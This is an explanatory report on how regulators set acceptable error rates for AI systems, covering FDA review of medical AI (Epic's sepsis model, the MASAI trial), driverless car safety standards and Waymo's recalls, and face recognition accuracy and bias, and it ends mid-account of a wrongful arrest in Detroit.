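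These plans make the acceptance criterion more important, since the developer applies it without a reviewer present. The FDA issued final, nonbinding guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025. The agency had accepted plans as early as 2020, before Congress gave it explicit authority, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

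The FDA has not yet finalised its broader guidance on the whole life of an AI device. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025), a draft released that January, recommends that developers submit information about their training data, validation and monitoring plans, along with evidence on whether the device benefits patients of different races, sexes and ages similarly. On 1 October 2026, the FDA listed finalising the draft among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will contain only recommendations. The American College of Radiology complained that the draft "encourages, but does not require" monitoring after release, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

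### A sepsis model that did worse than its maker reported

Some medical software reaches patients without FDA review. Epic's electronic records software, which many US hospitals use, included a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic had reported that the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

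Wong, Otles and colleagues independently tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in 2021. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At the alert threshold they studied, which was within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of all stays but caught only 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. About seven in eight flagged stays involved no sepsis. The model might have helped even fewer patients than it caught, because doctors had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of those cases.

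Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model before using it. In 2022 it released a new version, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data. Later work at Michigan suggested why the original model had scored better elsewhere. Kamran and colleagues reported in 2024 that its AUROC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.53 when they included only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test for sepsis. The model had apparently learned to recognise patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. A model can score well on an accuracy test this way, but its alerts are useless to doctors who are already treating the patient.

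The law partly explains why nobody outside the company had to check the model first. Congress has excluded some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device, if those professionals can independently review the basis for its advice. In September 2022 the FDA said in guidance that software predicting time-critical conditions such as sepsis is generally not excluded. In 2024 it authorised a sepsis test from another company, Prenosis, through the De Novo route. The Michigan result comes from one hospital system and an old version of the model, so it does not measure how Epic's current product performs.

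### A breast screening trial that tested the whole service

Sweden's MASAI trial is the strongest evidence that AI can improve a medical service. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in much of Europe. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, with the AI marking suspicious areas.

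The researchers mainly studied interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. These include cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be more dangerous. In January 2026 the researchers reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
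| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

To pass, screening with AI had to be no worse than the existing service, which the researchers defined as raising the rate of interval cancers by no more than 20%. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI group passed, but the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI did cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44%.

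The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would have appeared at a later screening, and finding them sooner may help. Others may have grown too slowly ever to harm the woman, in which case she was treated unnecessarily. Longer follow-up could help distinguish the two. The trial also used one AI system in one country, and radiologists made every final decision.

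MASAI measured what happened to patients when radiologists and software worked together, which neither the IDx-DR trial nor the Michigan study did. The trial was possible partly because Sweden already invites women to regular screening and records their cancers. Few developers could run a trial of 100,000 people for each product, let alone each update.

### Why generative AI does not fit this method

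IDx-DR analyses photographs of a patient's two eyes and gives one of two answers, so testers can collect representative photographs, establish the right answers and count the mistakes. They can rarely do this with generative AI, which produces text or images. For example, an AI-drafted report on a chest scan might describe a tumour correctly but put it in the wrong lung, omit a small fracture and recommend a needless second scan. To calculate sensitivity, testers would first have to decide which findings a report should contain, whether a tumour in the wrong place counts as found, and how serious each mistake is.

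The AI may also write a different report when given the same scan again. A chatbot's answers depend on the patient's earlier questions, so a conversation that begins with general information may end with the chatbot telling the patient not to go to hospital. Many medical products run on another company's general-purpose model, which that company may change without involving the medical developer. A change control plan works only for changes that the developer can describe in advance.

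By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative ones, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication. The agency has given several generative products "breakthrough" status, which speeds up contact with reviewers but does not permit sale. Two of these products draft reports on chest X-rays. A pilot programme lets some companies collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice. Many other companies avoid review by selling administrative tools, which the law doesn't treat as devices.

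### Testing software like a doctor

The FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. It contains 26 questions and changes no policy. It starts by grading risk by how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

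The paper then suggests assessing these products somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. Examiners test a medical student on a sample of what she might need to know rather than on every possible case, supervisors watch her work, and she gets a licence for a defined role. For the software, a set of benchmarks would serve as the exam. According to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), they would cover clinical knowledge, analysis, safe behaviour, communication, and consistent performance across different groups of patients.

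The next step would be "clinical confirmation", and the amount of evidence required would depend on the risk. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes several options, including a test on past patients' records, a prospective clinical study and a "shadow deployment". In a shadow deployment, the system that drafts scan reports would work on a hospital's incoming scans, but radiologists would never see its drafts. Researchers could then compare the drafts with the final reports without putting patients at risk.

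Exams for doctors work partly because a person who answers hard questions correctly can usually answer easier ones too, and knows when to ask for help. AI systems can fail on cases that look easy to people, so a high exam score is weaker evidence of how they will handle questions the exam left out.

The FDA suggests setting the pass mark for a device by comparing it with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). These could give very different thresholds. If the median family doctor recognises 70% of dangerous rashes and a panel of dermatologists recognises 95%, a device that recognises 80% meets the median clinician's standard but not the panel's. It would help patients who could otherwise see only a family doctor, and harm those a clinic sent to it instead of to a dermatologist.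 The FDA also raises the possibility of judging the clinician and the device as a team where they will work together, as MASAI did.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds a more basic gap. The paper does not discuss how to specify what a product with such varied outputs must do, though developers normally derive their acceptance criteria from such a specification. Covington adds that the paper doesn't say how much evidence each level of risk would require.

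### The dispute over how much to prove before release

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of the output, or watch for signs of deterioration. The argument for this approach is that no feasible test before release can cover everything people will ask a chatbot, so some failures will appear only in use.

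Accepting later data in place of earlier evidence puts the first patients at risk. If a chatbot correctly tells all 100 test patients with a medical emergency to seek help, it could still fail up to 3% of the time, by the zero-failure rule. If 1,000 people with emergencies consult it in the first month, up to 30 could get dangerous advice before the developer's first monthly review. Relying on later data is therefore easier to justify for a tool that explains test results to a nurse than for one that decides who needs an ambulance. It also depends on monitoring that works, and Lenz reports that in practice the FDA has been reluctant to accept this substitution.

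The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varied advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Business groups worry about delay. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two risk scales but wants the FDA to refine them. It warns that a system that is too strict or too lax could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. It also wants the FDA not to regulate software that the law doesn't define as a device.

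Groups representing hospitals and doctors are more concerned about who is responsible for mistakes. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products. These groups have an interest in this, since hospitals and doctors may have to check whatever developers don't. But they are right that a hospital can't see inside the model or learn of a change that nobody announces. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well and hospitals should vet and use them responsibly. In her experience, vendors don't always do their part.

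Some lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, the states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products, and the discussion paper leaves open whether its ideas would need a new law. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions even when their makers don't market them for health. People already ask general chatbots about their symptoms, so strict rules for medical products alone could leave these less tested chatbots as the easiest to use.

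The FDA has made draft guidance on generative AI another priority for the year to September 2027. A final version could take much longer. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

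## How safe must a driverless car be?

Under the first international rules for fully driverless systems, a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The requirement was already in the January draft, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes.

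The forum adopted two versions because countries check cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone sells it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into national law. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, asked the public how the draft might relate to future American rules.

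### The competent and careful driver

This standard is stricter than matching the average driver. Crash statistics include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose such people drive 5% of all miles but have 40% of the crashes. Everyone else has 60% of the crashes in 95% of the miles, so their crash rate is 63% of the average. A driverless car that only matched the average would crash 58% more often than those other drivers.

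The crash rate for careful drivers is unknown, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, therefore simulates a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger, and checks whether its own software would do better in the same emergency.

Careful driving requires anticipating hazards as well as reacting quickly to them. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6. According to Waymo's model, an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. The federal investigation file, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), records one injury. A careful driver might already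 have been going more slowly, expecting children to run into the road at that time of day. A model that starts only when the child appears cannot test whether the car should have slowed down earlier.

### What a manufacturer must supply

The developer, which vehicle law calls the manufacturer, must have an audited safety management system, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Such a system consists of procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the life of the driving system. An auditor might ask who in the company can block a software release and how near-miss reports reach the engineers.

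The manufacturer must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also show that its simulator is credible. For example, it could brake a car hard on a wet track, simulate the same manoeuvre and compare the stopping distances. If the simulated car stops five metres sooner, thousands of successful simulated emergency stops are weak evidence that the real car would stop in time.

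Test results support the claims in a safety case. One claim might be that the car stays stopped while a school bus is loading. The evidence could include simulated encounters, a track test with a real bus and records from public roads. A reviewer could ask whether any test used a bus that stood still for several minutes.

Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor and report on their performance. Each vehicle must also record safety-relevant data. After a crash, investigators could use this data to work out whether the system had detected a pedestrian and what it did next.

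### Why the rules contain few numbers

The drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, as Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the global regulation doesn't prescribe a single performance metric.

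One reason is probably the scope of Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some small light vehicles. A crash rate that suits a taxi on city streets would not suit a 40-tonne lorry on a motorway. A fixed list of track tests would also be easy to prepare for. A manufacturer could tune its software to stop for a dummy that steps out from the left at a set distance, and the car might still hit a child on a scooter. The death rate is the most important number, but it is too low to measure before release.

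Without numbers, two authorities can read the same safety case and disagree, yet countries that apply Regulation No. 185 generally accept each other's approvals. When Switzerland asked whether the requirements for an authority's expertise also apply to authorities that only receive an approval from abroad, the British representative answered that they apply only to those that grant one. A manufacturer therefore has some reason to look for a lenient authority. The forum is working on a guidance document, which could make decisions more consistent. China plans to add more detailed provisions to its own rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

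### Britain's additional aim

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same standard. It requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Like the UN rules, the Act sets no crash rate. The government planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

The Act's second aim is for roads in Great Britain to be safer with these vehicles than they would be without them. Safer cars do not guarantee this, because they can also add traffic. A robotaxi that crashes a fifth as often per mile as human drivers reduces crashes only if more than 20 of every 100 miles it drives replace miles people would have driven. The rest might replace train journeys or be empty trips between passengers. Regulators therefore need to know what people would have done without the robotaxi, which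 they cannot learn from testing the vehicle.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published the most detailed comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The table shows approximate numbers of crashes, derived from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

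| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

The column of crashes expected from human drivers is the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers calculate it as follows:

1. They count the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes on surface streets in the areas where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
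2. They divide this by the number of miles that people drove on those streets.
3. They give more weight to the parts of the city where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.
4. For the "any reported injury" category, they correct for crashes that never reach the police. NHTSA estimates that this is 32% of injury crashes, so 68 reported crashes stand for 100 real ones.

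The Waymo column comes from crash reports that the company must send to NHTSA. Like the human benchmark, it includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

The correction in the last step makes Waymo look only slightly better. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower. The figure for serious injuries doesn't use this kind of correction.

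Both rates count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo records only its own cars' miles, so comparing its crashed vehicles with the human crash rate would make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous.

Three serious crashes are too few to give a precise long-run average. By the usual method for rare events, they are compatible with an average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, which would be 85% to 99% fewer than human drivers have. Chance alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference.

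Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed papers. In the latest, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million driverless miles and reported about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. They also sorted the crashes into 11 types to see where the improvement came from. In Waymo's newer data, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, and 88 in front-to-rear collisions, against 169 expected. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, probably because a robotaxi can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind.

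### Weaknesses in the comparison

Waymo's own researchers chose the benchmark, the adjustments and the outcomes. Peer reviewers check whether the methods are sound, but they don't normally collect the data again. Waymo publishes the crash list, mileage and benchmark data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. It also worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. That study wasn't independent of Waymo either, but it found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models. Newer cars are therefore not the main reason for the difference.

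The count of serious crashes could be slightly low. Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks the case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Only three cases are confirmed, so two or three more would change the result noticeably, though Waymo would still be about 90% below the benchmark.

The comparison also covers only some kinds of driving. Waymo's cars operate in areas the company has mapped in detail, in cities with hardly any snow. The benchmark cannot adjust for the time of day, even though crashes are more common late at night. Waymo excludes freeways because it has driven too few miles on them, so the 95% figure does not cover freeway driving.

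The benchmark is the average crash rate of all drivers on these streets, including drunk drivers. The data indicate that Waymo's cars are much safer than that average. The difference is large enough that they are probably also safer than a competent, careful driver, but Waymo has not measured the crash rate of such drivers.

### Deaths and the 275-million-mile estimate

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Under the zero-failure rule, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

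Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost the same distance, but they included deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the rider. Neither Waymo ran into anyone, but RAND's death rate includes deaths regardless of fault.

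At the human rate, about three deaths would be expected over this distance. Two deaths are too close to three to show a difference, and are compatible with a rate as high as 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. With two deaths on record, meeting RAND's standard of proof would take about 580 million miles. This figure assumes that the national rate is the right comparison, but city streets usually have fewer deaths per mile than rural roads, and a lower benchmark would require more driving.

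Waymo accepts that its cars have driven too few miles to support a conclusion about deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately. It points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. When its software replaced the driver who started the crash, it avoided every crash, and when it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. This is encouraging, but the simulations only include crashes that human drivers had, so they would miss any new kind of fatal mistake the software might make.

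RAND's calculation also assumes that the system doesn't change. But Waymo's total covers years of software releases, and each update can remove old faults or add new ones.

### Robotaxis and school buses

In autumn 2025, an update caused some Waymo cars to stop for school buses and then drive on too early, a fault that the average does not show. US states require drivers to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing.

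Waymo explained the cause in a federal filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed the cars not to block priority vehicles such as buses. An update that reached much of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and moved off.

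Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Every affected car had a software fix by 17 November, before Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. The company reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally. Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to.

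At least one later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The federal accident investigators' preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. A safety case that covers only the software would miss this failure, because the assistant is part of the service.

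In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the company's fix for school bus violations had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty software was widely in use for only about two months and even a much lower rate could produce more incidents over the longer period since then. Outsiders cannot calculate the rate because NHTSA withheld the total from its public summary, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on the federal document. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, which is good news if accurate, but a car can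 pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket.

### Closed freeway lanes

A second fault returned after a recall. In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. On one day in May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then resumed it after updating the software in June to recognise the zones better and slow down in them.

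There were eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued another update on 6 November. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, according to the recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The next day, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

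California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entry into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country. On 19 November it filed two recalls. The recall for closed lanes had no permanent remedy yet, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

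The other recall concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the related software update on 6 November.

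| Recall filed | Fault | Vehicles or systems | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Driving on while a school bus was still signalling | 3,067 | Finished 17 November 2025; under federal review |
| 2 July 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Finished 29 June 2026; similar incidents from October |
| 19 November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | In development; no freeway trips meanwhile |
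| 19 November 2026 | Responding wrongly to manual traffic control | 4,488 | Finished 6 November 2026 |

The first two totals come from the federal filings. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 vehicles for each of the November recalls, which appears to be the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 instead, probably repeated from the July filing.

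### Whether a good average excuses a repeated fault

The best argument for tolerating such faults is that human drivers would replace any robotaxis taken off the road. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At that rate, if a city made Waymo drive 100,000 fewer miles a week and people drove those miles instead, the city could expect about one more injury crash every three weeks. Waymo also cites a later RAND study, which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

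This is a strong argument against taking every robotaxi off the road, but a regulator can choose a narrower restriction. Keeping the cars away from schools for an hour or two on school days would reduce their mileage only slightly. California stopped only freeway driving, which Waymo's crash comparison leaves out, so there was no good average crash rate for freeways to weigh against the fault.

A shared fault is also harder to contain than the same number of scattered mistakes. One person's misunderstanding of a stop arm affects only that person's driving, but a software update can give thousands of cars the same misunderstanding within weeks. Schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 violations between them. Even if none of these hurt anyone, that doesn't show the fault is harmless. By the zero-failure rule, up to 11% of such incidents could still injure someone, probably a child.

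The UN standard requires both good overall performance and freedom from unreasonable risk, so a good average would not be enough. US recall law also makes no exception for vehicles with a good overall record. Waymo has not asked for one over its cars passing stopped school buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, praised the company's record on pedestrian injuries but said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better", according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*.

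Whether the remaining risk is unreasonable depends on how badly the fault could hurt someone and how easily the company could prevent it. A rare, unforeseen mistake is easier to excuse than one the company knows about and could avoid by changing a route. If a fault comes back after a recall, the company may have misidentified the cause or relied on a flawed test of the fix, which weakens other claims in its safety case that rest on the same methods. But a regulator that insists on very fast repairs could make matters worse, because repairs can create new faults. A routine update introduced the school bus fault, so each fix needs testing for new faults as well as for the one it is meant to remove.

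## What error rate is acceptable when AI identifies or judges people?

Neither Britain nor the United States has a binding national limit on how often face recognition software may misidentify people or a benefits agency's software may wrongly accuse them of fraud. Police forces, shops and agencies mostly choose their own thresholds. People harmed by mistakes have little say in that choice and may never learn that software was involved.

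### One-to-one checks and one-to-many searches

Face recognition software scores how alike the faces in two photographs are, and reports a match when the score exceeds a decision threshold. At a passport gate it makes a one-to-one check, comparing a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. In a police investigation it usually makes a one-to-many search, comparing a picture of an unknown suspect with every photograph in a database.

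A search gives the same software far more chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. Someone using a stolen passport would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through the gate. But a search of a million faces involves a million comparisons, so on average it produces 10 false matches:

1,000,000 × (1 ÷ 100,000) = 10

Almost every such search would produce at least one false match. To limit false matches to one search in 1,000, the software would need a false match rate of about 1 in a billion comparisons. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes the same scaling, but warns that some products don't compare the suspect with each face separately, so testers have to measure those products' searches directly.

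Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more real ones. Police have often searched with no threshold. The software then returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, for an officer to look through. If the culprit isn't in the database, all eight faces belong to other people.

### NIST's results

The best products now do very well on good photographs. The 16 leading algorithms on NIST's leaderboard miss fewer than 1% of the people they should find, with false positives held at 0.3%, according to Policing Insight. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier based in France, announced that it had come first in all of NIST's police mugshot searches, including one of 12 million people. It also reported over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in searches of border photographs. Security camera pictures are much harder because the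 person may be far away, badly lit or wearing a hood.

Error rates also differ between groups, and false matches vary much more than misses. NIST searched a database of about 350,000 people from four parts of the world. With one product, searches for East Asian women produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which created more chances for a false match, but adjusting for this still leaves a difference of about 60 times. With another product, every group's rate stayed within three times the rate for East European women, so large differences are avoidable.

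Error rates also vary with age. In one-to-one comparisons, one algorithm wrongly matched two different Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72 attempts, and two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000.

Better cameras will not remove these differences. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting mostly causes misses, whereas false matches between similar faces happen even with excellent photographs. One possible cause is that the developer trained the software on too few faces from a group. NIST advises users to base the threshold on the group with the most false matches, which protects that group but misses more real matches in every group.

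### Britain's police database

British police compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the database's software for the Home Office, using about 180,000 photographs. The table shows how often the software found people who were in the test database, and how often it returned a false match for people who were not.

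| Threshold | People correctly found | False matches, everyone | False matches, Black women | False matches, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 finds about two more people in every 100 searches for someone in the database. It also raises the false match rate for Black women from 1.2% to 38.5%.

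Real searches could produce more false matches, because the police database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test. If false matches grow in proportion, the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to nearly one search in five. The zeros in the top row are also uncertain, because the laboratory used photographs of only 401 people. By the zero-failure rule, the true rate in a database of the test's size could be as high as 0.7%.

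Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the chiefs reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. That fall alone is a weak reason to prefer the lower threshold, because a search that returns only the wrong people also counts as a lead. To judge the trade-off, the police would need to know how many of the lost leads were correct.

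The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the two reporters which threshold forces now use. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was not told about the bias for over a year. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing".

### Live cameras

Police also use live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of its official guidance, recommends that in most situations no more than 1 in 1,000 passers-by cause a false alert. A senior officer in each force decides what error rate is acceptable.

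This limit is loose for a busy street. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (Metropolitan Police, 2026) reports that police scanned about 18,285 faces in Ilford, east London, on 6 January 2026 and got 12 alerts, all correct. At the recommended limit, the system could also have produced 18 false alerts, and most of the people flagged would then have been misidentified.

The force reported 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, a rate of 0.0003%, which is much lower than the guidance allows. Its minimum threshold in Ilford was 0.64. Computer Weekly reported that the National Physical Laboratory, in an earlier test of software that the force used, had found no significant difference between groups at a threshold of 0.6.

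Eight of the 10 false alerts were for Black people. The force said this imbalance was not statistically significant because the sample was so small, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. That claim is doubtful. If false alerts were independent and equally likely for everyone, the chance of eight or more out of 10 being for Black people would be above 5% only if about half the passers-by were Black. About 13.5% of Londoners are Black, although the share is higher in some places where the police put their cameras.

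The same problem affects the National Physical Laboratory's latest test, reported in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Some police forces use this software at a threshold of 55, on a scale that isn't comparable with the Met's. At that threshold, with a watchlist of 18,000, it would find 89% of wanted people and give a false alert for about 1 passer-by in 5,700. At a threshold of 50, the overall false alert rate of 1 in 1,900 would still meet the guidance, but the rate for Black women would be about 1 in 375. The laboratory therefore judged the software inequitable at 50.

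It judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. But there were only seven false alerts at that threshold, five of them apparently for one Black woman. With so few alerts, the test could have revealed only an enormous difference. "No significant difference" is weak evidence that groups are treated equally unless the test was large enough to detect a difference that matters.

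Even when the false alert rate is low, most alerts can be wrong, because few of the people scanned are wanted. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against facial recognition, reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that police scanned over 330,000 faces in a pilot at London railway stations and got one alert, which was wrong. In Croydon, by contrast, fixed cameras led to 173 arrests in about six months. Whether the cameras are worthwhile depends heavily on where the police put them.

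### From a match to a wrongful arrest

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched for him using a still from the shop's security video. The software returned 243 possible matches, ranked by similarity. An old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams was ninth, and the examiner chose it as the best match.

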